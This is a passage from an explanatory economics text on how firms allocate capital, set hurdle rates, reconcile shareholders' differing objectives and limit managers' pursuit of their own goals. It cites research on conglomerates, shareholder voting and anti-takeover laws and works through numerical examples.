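Henry Armour and David Teece tested the hypothesis in 1978 on US oil companies. Between 1955 and 1968, companies with the multidivisional structure earned about two percentage points more on shareholders' equity than the others. Between 1969 and 1973, when most of the companies had adopted the structure, the difference disappeared. Armour and Teece expected this, because companies no longer differ in an advantage once they have all copied it. But better-run companies may have reorganized sooner, which could explain some of the earlier difference.

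The sociologist Robert Freeland disputes the claim that Sloan succeeded at General Motors by keeping division managers out of policy. Using the company's records from the 1920s to the 1950s, he argues that Sloan deliberately blurred the line between head office and divisions. Sloan let division managers help make the policies they would carry out, because managers who had no say might resist. Representatives of the owners, notably the du Pont family, often wanted a stricter separation. On Freeland's account, General Motors did well while the line was blurred and declined after it moved toward the textbook structure, which separates policy from operations. This history weakens the claim about Sloan, but other things changed at General Motors too, and one company can't settle which structure is better.

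### Does head office pick winners?

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, makes the case for letting head office allocate capital. Head office can move money from one project to another, whereas a bank can refuse a loan but can't take money from one borrower's project and give it to another's. Stein writes that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers in this competition" (quoted in Brusco and Panunzi 2005).

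Suppose two divisions have $5 million each, can't borrow, and could each use $10 million. Each division's projects are equally likely to earn 20% or 4%. As separate companies, they would earn 12% on average. A head office that can recognize the better division gives it all $10 million. At least one division has projects that earn 20% three-quarters of the time, so the average return rises to 16%. The gain depends entirely on head office's judgment, and Stein concludes that head office may do better with a small and focused set of projects. Division managers may also work less hard to earn cash if head office is likely to give it to another division.

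Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, used the sudden fall in oil prices in 1986 to test whether divisions share money. The fall hurt oil companies' cash flow but gave their non-oil businesses no obvious reason to invest less. These businesses still cut investment significantly compared with others in their industries. The cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidized the year before.

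Lamont argued that the companies ran short of cash and found it expensive to raise more. Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, found that most of the 26 companies in the sample were not short of cash. Cash flow rose at six of them. DuPont's rose by more than $750 million, yet the company cut its total investment by $309 million. More than half of the companies bought back shares that year, and the group's cash and securities grew by over 25%. Schnure concluded that the companies had probably found fewer projects worth doing. A lack of good projects explains the cuts in oil better than the cuts in unrelated businesses. If companies with plenty of money cut every division's budget because one industry was in trouble, their tradeoffs were even less consistent than Lamont supposed.

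Studies of broader samples also found signs of poor allocation. *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies* (Shin and Stulz, 1996) found that in firms with at least five divisions, the smallest invested more when the others had more cash, but its own cash flow and sales growth made no clear difference. Shin and Stulz thought the best explanation was "bureaucratic rigidity", meaning that each division gets a fairly fixed share of whatever the firm has to spend. Their published article, *Are Internal Capital Markets Efficient?* (Shin and Stulz, 1998), found that divisions in general depend more on their own cash flow than on that of other divisions. But a division with better opportunities than the rest of the firm was no more likely to benefit from the other divisions' cash.

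Head office may also have a reason to favor weak divisions. *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (NBER, 1998) gives the example of Gucci handbags and Gucci perfume. Both divisions gain if both protect the brand's reputation, but either manager could look better for a while by cutting quality. In the model in *The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000), head office can keep such managers cooperating by moving money toward the division with poorer opportunities. Money goes to the better division when the two are similar, but can go to the worse one when they differ greatly. In the data, firms whose divisions had more varied opportunities were worth less. Diversified firms were worth 9.6% less on average than comparable collections of specialized firms, though some were worth more.

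Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, suggest that head office bribes managers to stop lobbying. The chief executive, who also works for outside investors, may prefer to bribe them with investment funds instead of cash. Scharfstein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* examined 1979 data on 165 conglomerates. Their divisions in manufacturing industries with good prospects tended to invest less than independent firms, and those in industries with poor prospects tended to invest more. The pattern was stronger where managers owned little of the company.

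*Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets* (Maksimovic and Phillips 2006) explains a serious weakness in these comparisons. A firm that is outstanding at one business should specialize in it, while a firm that is about equally good at two should do both. Conglomerates may therefore differ from specialists before head office allocates anything, and a division's prospects may differ from those of the independent firms that researchers use to measure them. The data are also poor, because firms decide for themselves how to report their divisions, and in more than 80% of cases the standard database assigned a division to an industry that wasn't its largest. In 2002, Maksimovic and Phillips used census data on individual factories instead and found that conglomerates on the whole invested efficiently.

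### The same rate for different risks

A common hurdle rate makes tradeoffs consistent only between projects of similar risk. Investors who can earn 7% from a water utility won't accept 7% from a chain of casinos. If a company that owns both requires a 9% return from each, it will reject water projects that would have satisfied investors and accept casino projects that return too little for their risk.

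The error can be large. A project that pays $1 a year forever is worth $10 at a discount rate of 10% and $12.50 at 8%, so using 8% when the correct rate is 10% inflates the project's value by 25%. In *The WACC Fallacy*, Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2011) looked for the effects of this mistake in US conglomerates between 1987 and 2007. WACC, the weighted average cost of capital, is the average return that a firm's lenders and shareholders require. The researchers measured each division's risk by how strongly share prices in its industry move with the whole market.

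Divisions that were riskier than their firm's largest division invested more than other factors could explain, and safer ones invested less. A division whose proper discount rate was about 1.4 percentage points above the largest division's invested roughly a tenth more than average. We would expect this pattern if firms applied the discount rate suited to their main business to every division.

Krüger and colleagues estimated the cost from 6,366 acquisitions of businesses outside the buyer's industry. When the target was riskier than the buyer, the buyer's shares did worse on the announcement, by about 0.8% of the buyer's value, or around $16 million per deal.

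The investment pattern was weaker when a division was large compared with the main one, when the firm's divisions differed widely in risk, and when the chief executive owned more of the company. It also faded over time. Krüger and colleagues interpret this as bounded rationality, since managers seem to choose the discount rate more carefully when a mistake would cost more.

### Hurdle rates that rarely change

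Until recently, researchers learned about firms' discount rates mostly from surveys. For *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), a team read 74,000 paragraphs from calls between managers and investors in 2002–2021. Most firms used a single discount rate, usually well above their own estimate of their cost of capital. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9% or 9.5% but required new projects to earn 15%.

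Firms' discount rates averaged 15.7%, while their perceived cost of capital averaged 8.4%. Part of this gap arises because many firms leave head-office costs out of their project forecasts and raise the discount rate to compensate. Among firms that clearly counted all such costs, the average discount rate was 11.5%.

Firms' discount rates also respond slowly to changes in the cost of capital. When a firm's perceived cost of capital changed by one percentage point, its discount rate hardly moved within two years and moved by only about a quarter of a point after three or four. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), which covers a larger set of about 3,000 firms, reports that most firms revise their estimate of the cost of capital every year but change their discount rate less than once in five years. The slow response is therefore not simply a failure to notice that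 the cost has changed. *Sticky Discount Rates*, a related presentation, quotes the packaging company Ball in 2015 as saying that its rate had been 9% "for a long time", although its cost of capital had fallen below 6%.

A high required return that never changes can still make divisions consistent with one another, because equally risky projects must meet the same required return in every division. But the firm then turns down projects that would earn more than its investors require. In the conference-call data, when the gap between the firm's required return and its investors' widened by one percentage point, the firm's investment rate fell by about 0.8 points over the following year.

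Many managers defended stable rates as protection against executives who want to build empires. A high rate might also correct for optimism. If division managers routinely add three points to their forecasts, a 12% hurdle rate admits projects that actually earn 9% or more, but it penalizes managers who forecast honestly, because their projects must actually earn 12%.

Gormsen and Huber report that since 2016 several of the largest energy companies have used lower rates for greener divisions, such as renewable energy. Different rates are consistent if investors accept a lower return on green projects. Otherwise, they recreate the problem of the two factories.

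### Why divisions distort their reports

Both of head office's methods for finding the internal price of money depend on what the divisions report. Suppose the motor division's manager overstates the return on every project by four percentage points. Head office now gives motors $40 million instead of $20 million and, according to the reported figures, the last dollar earns 14% in both divisions. In fact it earns 14% in bicycles and 10% in motors, and the company loses $400,000 a year.

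Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called efforts to sway a decision-maker influence activities. In their 1988 analysis, these efforts take up time that managers could have spent on their work and can lead to worse decisions. A manager may spend weeks on a persuasive investment proposal even if head office sees through it, because a plain one would look weak beside everyone else's.

Head office can reduce the waste by listening to managers less. As Gibbons explains, Milgrom and Roberts suggested that rules restricting the flow of information, or a manager's freedom to respond to it, might limit influence activities. For example, the bicycle company might fix its budget at $60 million for bicycles and $40 million for motors for three years, whatever the managers say. If the prospects for bicycles and motors don't change, this costs the same $400,000 a year as the exaggeration did, but it is worthwhile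 if the managers would otherwise spend more than $400,000 worth of time a year arguing over the money.

Williamson treated the costs of bureaucracy as an unwelcome result of bringing more activities into one firm. Michael Powell argued in 2015 that firms choose bureaucracy to limit attempts to influence decision-makers. When two companies merge, fewer people control both, so others have more to gain by influencing them. The merged firm therefore needs stricter rules about who may ask for what. Stronger financial incentives might not replace these rules. Gibbons quotes the economist Bengt Holmström, who concluded after 25 years of work on incentives that "attempts to bring the market inside the firm are generally misguided".

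Powell's argument also suggests another explanation for the fixed budget shares that Shin and Stulz described. A head office that keeps each division's share the same every year may be failing to notice good projects, or it may have decided that asking divisions about their projects would invite too much exaggeration. We can't tell which is true from data on investment and cash flow alone.

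## Do shareholders agree on what a firm should pursue?

A head office that gives every division the same hurdle rate is trying to earn as much as possible for the firm's owners. But owners can want different things: some need money soon while others are saving for old age, and some tolerate risks that others would pay to avoid. If the firm had to combine their preferences, Arrow's theorem would apply. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that a firm maximizes its market value, which is what investors would pay for it. This assumption makes sense under shareholder unanimity, meaning that all shareholders rank the firm's possible plans the same way, whatever their personal tastes.

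### Patient and impatient owners

Suppose Grace and Henry each own half of the bicycle company. Grace wants to spend her money now, and Henry is saving for retirement. The company can pay out $1 million today, or invest it and pay out $1.2 million in a year. Both owners can borrow and lend at 10%. At that rate, $1.2 million in a year is worth 1.2/1.1, or about $1.09 million, today. Both owners therefore prefer the investment. Even Grace does, because she can borrow about $545,000 today against her $600,000 share of next year's payout, but would get only $500,000 if the company paid out now.

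Economists call this result Fisher separation, after Irving Fisher. The company chooses the plan with the highest present value, and the owners use the capital market to spread the money over time as they like. Differences in patience made groups inconsistent in Jackson and Yariv's model, but they don't cause that problem here because each owner borrows or lends until they value a dollar next year at its market price.

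The owners must face the same interest rate, though. If Grace had to pay 25% on loans, she could borrow only $480,000 against next year's payout, so she would want the money now. Henry could lend $500,000 at 10% and have $550,000 next year, so he would still prefer the investment.

### Owners with different attitudes to risk

Satterthwaite (1981) argues in *On the Scope of the Stockholder Unanimity Theorems* that, under some conditions, owners with different attitudes toward risk all judge a risky plan alike. They therefore do not always need a political fight to decide whose attitude prevails.

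Suppose next summer will be either dry or wet. A shareholder's personal state price for a dry summer is the amount they would give up today to get one more dollar if the summer is dry. It depends on how likely they think a dry summer is, how patient they are and how badly they would need the money. Consider a small change of plan that adds Δy₀ dollars per share today and Δy(s) dollars next year in state s. Its value per share to shareholder i is

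Vᵢ = Δy₀ + Σₛ πᵢ(s)Δy(s)

Here πᵢ(s) is the shareholder's personal state price, and the sum covers both kinds of summer. The shareholder favors the change if Vᵢ is positive.

Now suppose shareholders can freely trade some securities. Security j costs qⱼ and pays aⱼ(s) in state s. Each shareholder buys or sells it until one more unit is worth exactly its price to them:

qⱼ = Σₛ πᵢ(s)aⱼ(s)

Suppose also that someone could reproduce the change in the company's future payoffs by holding zⱼ units of each security, so that Δy(s) = Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ(s). Then

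Σₛ πᵢ(s)Δy(s) = Σⱼ zⱼ Σₛ πᵢ(s)aⱼ(s) = Σⱼ zⱼqⱼ

The last expression contains only market prices, so every shareholder puts the same value on the change. This condition is called spanning. Ekern and Wilson (1974), in *On the Theory of the Firm in an Economy with Incomplete Markets*, showed that spanning leads to unanimity. They also found that shareholders agree if they care only about the average and variance of their returns. Hayne Leland published related work the same year.

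For example, suppose a bond costs $0.90 and pays $1 next year. A share in the bicycle company costs $1.70 and pays $3 after a dry summer or $1 after a wet one. The company is considering a sunshade for bicycles, which would cost $1 per share today and bring in an extra $2.60 per share if the summer is dry and nothing if it is wet. An investor could get the same payoffs by buying 1.3 shares for $2.21 and borrowing $1.17, to be repaid with $1.30. After a dry summer the shares pay $3.90, which leaves $2.60 after repaying the loan. After a wet one they pay $1.30, just enough to repay it. This costs the investor $1.04 today, so every shareholder values the sunshade's payoffs at $1.04, more than the $1 cost, and wants the company to go ahead.

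Now suppose nobody can borrow or lend, so the share is the only security. Grace owns an ice-cream shop and would need money more after a wet summer. Henry is a farmer and would need it more after a dry one.

| | Value today of $1 if dry | Value today of $1 if wet | Value of one share | Gain per share from the sunshade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | $0.35 | $0.65 | $1.70 | −$0.09 |
| Henry | $0.45 | $0.35 | $1.70 | +$0.17 |

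The two shareholders agree on what a share is worth but disagree about the sunshade, and no market price can settle their disagreement. They would still agree about simply making more bicycles. If an expansion paid an extra $1.80 per share after a dry summer and $0.60 after a wet one, it would pay three-fifths of what an existing share pays in each case, so both would value it at three-fifths of a share, or $1.02.

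The argument also assumes that the firm takes prices as given. If its plans affect its share price, a shareholder about to sell wants a high price, while one about to buy more wants a low price. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025), a survey of fifty years of this research, therefore distinguishes agreement before shareholders trade from agreement afterwards, which is easier to achieve. In one of its examples, shareholders who care only about the average and variance of their returns agree after trading. They are all satisfied with the plan before trading only if nobody needs to trade shares or the firm's output is free of risk.

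Spanning may matter less in a very large economy. Hart (1979) showed in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* that if each firm is negligible relative to the economy, its shareholders want it to maximize market value even without spanning. They may still disagree about how to do it, since they must guess what investors would pay for a plan unlike anything on the market. Zierhut and Hara add that the result relies on strong assumptions, for example that each production plan leads to only one possible market outcome.

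### Weighting the owners' valuations

When markets are incomplete, so that people can't trade every risk separately, a firm could still add up its owners' valuations. Jacques Drèze proposed in 1974 that it should maximize

Σᵢ θᵢVᵢ

where θᵢ is the fraction of the firm that owner i holds after trading. If this sum is positive for some change of plan, the owners who gain can compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed a similar rule in 1979, but they weighted each owner by the fraction held before trading.

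The two rules can give opposite answers. Suppose Grace starts with 70% of the company and Henry with 30%, and Grace then sells Henry a 40% stake. Under Drèze's rule, the sunshade is worth 0.3 × (−0.09) + 0.7 × 0.17, or about +$0.09 per share, so the firm should accept it. Under Grossman and Hart's rule, it is worth 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × 0.17, or about −$0.01 per share, so the firm should reject it.

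Under Drèze's rule, the firm serves those who own it after the market has closed, when its decision can no longer affect share prices. Grossman and Hart wanted managers to serve the original owners, who care about the price at which they can sell their shares. They assumed that each owner expects the market to value a new plan exactly as that owner does. If Grace and Henry value the plan differently, they can't both be right. Zierhut and Hara describe an example by Egbert and Hildegard Dierker in which such mistaken beliefs lead a firm to choose a plan even though its original owners could all be better off if they changed it and compensated one another.

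Both rules resemble Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities, but Harsanyi left the unit and the weights open. These rules measure everyone's gains in today's dollars and weight them by number of shares. To apply them, however, the manager has to know every owner's personal state prices. If the manager asked, Grace could exaggerate her dislike of the sunshade, just as division managers exaggerate the returns on their projects.

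### Customers, workers and owners of rival firms

Owners can disagree even when markets are complete, if the firm is large enough to affect prices or wages. Suppose the bicycle company has a million shares and could earn an extra $600,000 by raising its price by $20. Someone with 100 shares who buys one bicycle gains $60 as an owner and loses $20 as a customer. Someone with ten shares who buys one gains only $6 and loses $20, and so would vote against the increase. An owner who works for the company may prefer higher wages to higher profits.

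Shareholders can also disagree because some of them own shares in a rival firm. Suppose the price increase would instead cost the company $200,000 in profit, because many customers would switch to a competitor, whose profit would rise by $500,000. An investor who owned only the bicycle company's shares would oppose the increase. An investor with 1% of each firm would favor it, losing $2,000 on one and gaining $5,000 on the other. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, note that managers who served such investors might avoid some coordination failures between firms. But they might also exploit customers as a monopoly would, without making any agreement that antitrust law could forbid.

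Common ownership of rivals is widespread because so many people invest through the same large funds, but its effect on prices is disputed. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that it had raised US airfares by 3 to 7% on the average route. In 2022 Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone attributed the link between common ownership and fares to the airlines' market shares, which were part of the measure of common ownership, rather than to who owned them.

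### Owners with a conscience

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom, and leave good causes to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, since shareholders can donate their own dividends, but disagree when a company can prevent harm more cheaply than its owners could undo it. In their example, a Walmart shareholder worried about mass shootings may achieve more by getting the company to stop selling high-capacity gun magazines than by spending the profits on gun control.

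In their model, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution that harms other people. An owner who gives the damage a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean method if

100 > 150 − 60λ

This requires λ to be above 5/6. If most votes belong to such owners, maximizing market value is not what the owners want.

Share prices don't reflect owners' objections to pollution. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they make themselves, so the same owners would pay full price for shares in a company that already pollutes. Suppose they have voted for a clean method, which makes their company worth $100 instead of $150. A bidder offers $120 for it and announces that anyone who refuses will later have to sell for $110. Each small owner knows that one decision is very unlikely to affect the outcome and sells. The bidder switches to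 the dirty method and gains $30. No one has a financial reason to buy a dirty company for $150 and clean it up, because it would then be worth only $100. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift", though they acknowledge that US law now makes such bids difficult.

They therefore want shareholders to vote on broad questions of policy. A company could prevent frivolous proposals by requiring the support of perhaps 5% of its shares before holding a vote. *The New Corporate Governance* argues that shareholder welfare also explains investors' behavior better than market value does, since some investors now press companies to do things that may lower the share price.

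A critic in ProMarket replies that market value is easy to monitor. For example, when a US company receives competing takeover bids, the board must accept the highest. Managers told to maximize welfare, by contrast, could pass off their own preferences as those of the owners. In *Maximizing shareholder welfare*, Mejia and Bonaldi (2025) criticize the proposal on moral grounds. They also criticize assumptions it shares with much of the research on corporate law. One moral problem is that the people who breathe the pollution get no vote, and the richest owners get the most votes.

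Hart and Zingales concede that if owners' ethical views differ enough, the known problems of voting might make market value the better practical goal. The case for their proposal therefore depends partly on how much investors disagree.

### How far investors disagree

Patrick Bolton, Tao Li and colleagues placed institutional investors on a line based on their 2012 voting records, much as political scientists do with members of Congress. Socially responsible funds were at one end and investors who cared most about money were at the other. If investors differed only in this way, Duncan Black's result suggests that majority votes would be consistent. But Bolton and colleagues also found a second dimension, which separated investors who wanted to discipline managers from those who usually supported them.

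According to the Ash Center's *How Well Do Voting Choice Policies Represent Investor Preferences?*, Montagnes, Peskowitz and Sridharan surveyed 3,485 members of the public, each of whom judged 37 of 46 issues that might come up at shareholder meetings. Democrats and Republicans differed sharply on environmental and social issues, such as whether a company should aim for net-zero emissions. They differed less on how companies should be governed, where more people were unsure. The survey asked what people would ideally want, without mentioning costs, so it doesn't measure how much profit they would give up for it.

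Most of these people don't vote on company policy, even if they own shares through a fund. Semafor's *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 20% of the average company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. These fund managers have usually cast the votes themselves. Stocklin (2025) reports that in 2025 BlackRock voted against 98% of environmental and social proposals from shareholders, and Vanguard supported none. Many of their investors would have voted differently.

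### Passing votes to fund investors

All three managers now offer pass-through voting, which lets some investors decide how the fund votes their portion of its shares, usually by choosing from a menu of policies. Few individuals have taken it up. Of the roughly 10 million Vanguard investors eligible in 2024, 82,000 made a choice. Large institutions seem more interested. Malenko and Malenko (2025), in *Voting Choice*, report that by the third quarter of 2025, investors who together held more than 20% of BlackRock's eligible assets, worth over $800 billion, had opted to control their votes.

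The menus fit people's views only roughly. Montagnes and colleagues compared stockholders' survey answers with 14 policies on offer. On average, the closest policy matched a stockholder's views on about 77% of the issues on which they had an opinion.

Wider use could still change what companies do. Brav, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, studied Vanguard's program and estimated that 16 close votes in 2024 and 2025 would have gone the other way if the program had covered all of Vanguard's index funds. In 2024, this would have defeated two proposals that challenged management and had Vanguard's support. In 2025, it would have helped challengers whom Vanguard opposed. However, investors who haven't yet chosen a voting policy may want something different from the early volunteers.

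Letting a fund's investors choose between voting themselves and delegating to the manager can also make votes less informed. In Malenko and Malenko's model, the manager has information about whether a proposal will raise profits. If all investors want the same thing, choice helps, because those who know more than the manager vote themselves and the rest delegate. But when investors disagree, those with strong views may vote even if they know little about the proposal's effect on profits, and their mistakes hurt everyone. The manager also has less reason to study proposals when casting fewer votes. Malenko and Malenko find that if even moderate investors develop strong views, investors as a group can be better off leaving every vote to the manager. If only investors who already hold extreme views become more extreme, choice is better than full delegation, because the moderates still delegate.

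Gomtsian and Gosling (2026) heard similar concerns when they interviewed 46 executives from 33 organizations in the UK market for *The Emergence of Pass-Through Voting and its Implications for Shareholder Stewardship*. Many UK and European fund managers feared that companies would pay less attention to them if they lost control of the votes. Some pension funds and other large investors wanted that control because they hold shares through several managers and want all of those shares voted the same way. Pass-through voting can therefore make a pension fund's votes more consistent while splitting the fund manager's votes on a single proposal.

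### An objective that changes with the owners

If the conditions for unanimity hold, a firm can act as if its market value were its utility function. That value comes from market prices rather than the owners' tastes, so the firm may rank its plans differently when prices change. This is as coherent as dropping a product when customers stop buying it. The conditions are most plausible for routine decisions, such as choosing between two equally good steel suppliers, where owners have little reason to care about anything except cost.

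The sunshade is a harder case. The company rejects the idea while Grace owns 70% of the shares and adopts it once Henry does. If Grace later buys her shares back, the company may reverse its decision and scrap the new machines at a loss. This can happen even if the managers have faithfully carried out the majority owner's wishes throughout, and neither owner has changed their mind or learned anything new about the summer.

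## Do managers pursue the owners' objective?

Grace and Henry can each make trouble for a manager who ignores them, because each owns a large part of the bicycle company. Someone with 100 shares out of a million has little influence and little reason to study what the managers do. If every shareholder's stake is that small, managers may be able to pursue their own goals, even when the shareholders agree with one another.

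### Who controls a large corporation?

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined the 200 largest US corporations outside finance. For each one, they looked for a person or group with enough votes to choose the board. More than half of the votes was clearly enough, and Berle and Means thought about 20% usually was too, because the other shareholders were too scattered to organize. Some people also gained control through legal devices. For example, someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of another can control the second with only 26% of its capital.

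Berle and Means classed a corporation as under management control if they found no such person or group. This category included 44% of the 200 corporations and 58% of their combined wealth. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned less than 1% of its stock.

These figures are inexact. The 20% threshold was a judgment, and Berle and Means often lacked good records and had to presume that no large owner existed. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin objected in 1974 that families could hide their control by spreading shares among relatives, trusts and other companies. The evidence that managers themselves own little is better. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a study of large public firms in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of their company.

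### Sales, growth and staff

William Baumol proposed in 1959 that managers maximize sales revenue rather than profit, as long as profit is high enough to satisfy shareholders. Managers' pay and prestige may depend more on the size of the firm than on its profit.

Suppose the bicycle company can sell Q bicycles a year at a price of 600 − Q/100 dollars. Each bicycle costs $200 to make, and the company also has fixed costs of $1 million. Then

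Revenue = 600Q − Q²/100

Profit = 400Q − Q²/100 − 1,000,000

Profit is highest when one more bicycle adds nothing to it, so 400 − Q/50 = 0 and Q = 20,000. Revenue is highest when 600 − Q/50 = 0, so Q = 30,000. If shareholders insist on a profit of at least $2.75 million, the company can sell at most 25,000 bicycles.

| What the managers maximize | Bicycles | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
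| Profit | 20,000 | $400 | $8.00 million | $3.00 million |
| Revenue, with a profit of at least $2.75 million | 25,000 | $350 | $8.75 million | $2.75 million |
| Revenue, with no minimum profit | 30,000 | $300 | $9.00 million | $2.00 million |

The two goals also lead to different reactions to a rent increase. If the rent rises by $90,000, a profit maximizer still makes 20,000 bicycles, because the rent doesn't depend on output. Baumol's managers would have to cut output to 24,000 and raise the price to $360 to keep the profit at $2.75 million.

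Robin Marris argued in 1964 that managers want their firm to grow quickly but fear a takeover. For example, the bicycle company's shares might be worth $120 million if it grew by 4% a year, $100 million at 8% and $70 million at 12%, because faster growth requires less profitable projects. If a raider could profit by buying the company for less than $90 million, the managers would choose 8%, although the owners would prefer 4%.

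In Oliver Williamson's 1964 model, managers value a large staff, perks such as company cars, and profit beyond the minimum that shareholders demand, and they trade these off against one another. The model implies that firms hire more staff than they need in good years and can cut many of them in bad years without producing less.

All three models describe coherent maximizers. Baumol's managers, for example, prefer any plan that meets the profit requirement to any plan that doesn't, and among plans that meet it they prefer the one with the highest sales. Nobody could use this ranking as a money pump. The owners lose $250,000 a year only because the managers consistently want something different from what the owners want. Cyert and March's coalition, by contrast, may have no single ranking.

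### Agency costs

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) explains how conflicts between managers and owners arise and who pays for them. Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth $1 million and is considering spending $100,000 of its money on a grand office that the founder values at $60,000. As sole owner, the founder would bear the full cost and decide against it. After selling half the shares, the founder would bear only $50,000 of the cost and would go ahead.

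Investors who foresee this will pay only $450,000 for half of the company. The founder ends up with $450,000 in cash, shares worth $450,000 and an office he or she values at $60,000, for a total of $960,000. The founder therefore loses $40,000 by being unable to make a believable promise of restraint, and would gain by paying an auditor $10,000 to make the promise believable.

Jensen and Meckling identified three kinds of agency costs: what owners spend on monitoring managers, what managers spend to reassure owners, and the loss from decisions that still don't serve the owners. Eliminating that loss may cost more than it saves, so some can remain even in a well-designed firm.

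Owners have several ways to reduce the conflict, and each has problems:

- **Pay.** Shares and bonuses give managers a stake in the results, but the stake may be small. Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated in 1990 that a typical chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth.
- **Boards.** Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but the chief executive may influence who becomes a director. Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, contrasts a study that found lower returns when the chief executive also chaired the board with another that found little difference.
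- **Debt.** Managers who must pay lenders have less cash to waste, but debt can also encourage reckless bets. If a company owes $90 million and has $100 million, its shareholders own the remaining $10 million. A gamble with an even chance of leaving $180 million or nothing would be worth $45 million to them on average, although it would reduce the company's average value to $90 million.
- **Takeovers.** If bad management lowers the share price, a raider can buy the company cheaply and replace the managers. But the raider may want an empire too, and managers can often block the bid.

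### Bonuses and unmeasured work

Stronger incentives can also do harm when a job includes work that is hard to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that a bonus for one task discourages an employee from spending time on other tasks, because doing so means giving up some of the bonus.

Suppose a plant manager on a fixed salary is content to work 40 hours a week and divides them as the company asks. The manager spends 20 hours on production, which yields $100 an hour, and 20 on maintenance, which prevents $150 of future repairs an hour, a saving nobody can trace to the manager. The company gains $5,000 a week. It then offers a bonus of 10% of production. The manager drops maintenance and works 45 hours on production, which yields $4,500, or $4,050 after the bonus. Measured output has more than doubled, but the company is $950 a week worse off.

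Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be best even when a firm can measure part of the work perfectly. A firm can also give production and maintenance to different people, so that a bonus for one task doesn't draw time from the other.

Top executives face a similar temptation. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a 2005 article, and about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. They may still care about shareholders but believe that investors would punish a missed target more than neglected maintenance.

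### When takeovers became harder

Bertrand and Mullainathan studied what managers want by looking at what managers did when they had less to fear from takeovers. In the 1980s and early 1990s, 30 US states passed business combination laws, which made a raider wait three to five years before merging with a target or selling its assets, unless the target's board had agreed in advance. Raiders often needed to sell assets to repay what they had borrowed for the bid.

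Each law applied to firms incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware corporation and the other by a California corporation, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. The local economy should have affected both factories in the same way. The data covered factories owned by about 1,000 companies between 1976 and 1995.

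| Outcome | Change after a law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1% |
| Office workers' wages | Up about 4% |
| Chance that a firm closed or sold a factory in a given year | Down about 2 percentage points, from 9% |
| Chance that a factory was new to the firm in a given year | Down about 2 percentage points, from 6–7% |
| Total size of the firm | No clear change |
| Return on capital | Down about 0.8 percentage points |

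Managers who want sales or growth should have expanded once the laws protected them from takeovers. Instead, they seemed to avoid difficult decisions, such as closing old factories or opening new ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan called this the quiet life. The only sign of empire building they found was a rise of roughly 10% in employment at head offices and similar sites, as Williamson's model would predict.

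These conclusions depend on whether the laws protected managers. Catan and Kahan (2014), in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, argue that the laws hardly mattered, because most firms already had a stronger defense, the poison pill. A pill lets every shareholder except the raider buy new shares at a discount once the raider's stake passes a set level. For example, if a raider owns 20 of a company's 100 shares, worth $10 each, and the other shareholders buy 80 new shares at $5 each, the raider's stake falls from 20% to 11% and loses about 22% of its value. Boards can adopt a pill at short notice, and Delaware's highest court approved pills in 1985, three years before the state passed its anti-takeover law.

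Catan and Kahan checked how Bertrand and Mullainathan's method would classify 2,391 firms. It gave the wrong year of takeover protection for 10.5% of them, and for 66% when they took poison pills into account. With pills included, 63% of the comparisons between protected and unprotected firms were wrong.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's estimates stayed about the same when they left out Delaware firms, which made up 45% of the sample. If pills already protected those firms, leaving them out should have made the estimated effects larger. Either Delaware's law did matter, or something other than takeover protection produced the results.

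Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, take a middle position. They agree that a law's effect depends on other laws, court rulings and the defenses a firm already has, but note that using a poison pill can have drawbacks for managers, so a law might still help them. In a simple analysis, they linked business combination laws to changes in all seven financial measures they tested. After they accounted for the legal setting, clear links remained only for debt, overhead spending and asset growth.

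Baker reexamined these results and found that, because of the timing of the laws, the usual method sometimes compares newly protected firms with firms that have had protection for years. Suppose a law lowers a firm's return by one percentage point in each year it applies. Firms in their first and fourth years of protection both lose one point, so comparing them shows no effect. In other cases, such comparisons can exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. Using methods designed to avoid this problem, Baker found little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect. A later version, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, keeps this conclusion.

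Baker's tests used company accounts rather than the factory records on wages and closures, so they don't directly refute the quiet-life hypothesis. But they make it unwise to treat the laws as a clean experiment on what managers want.

### Managers who change firms

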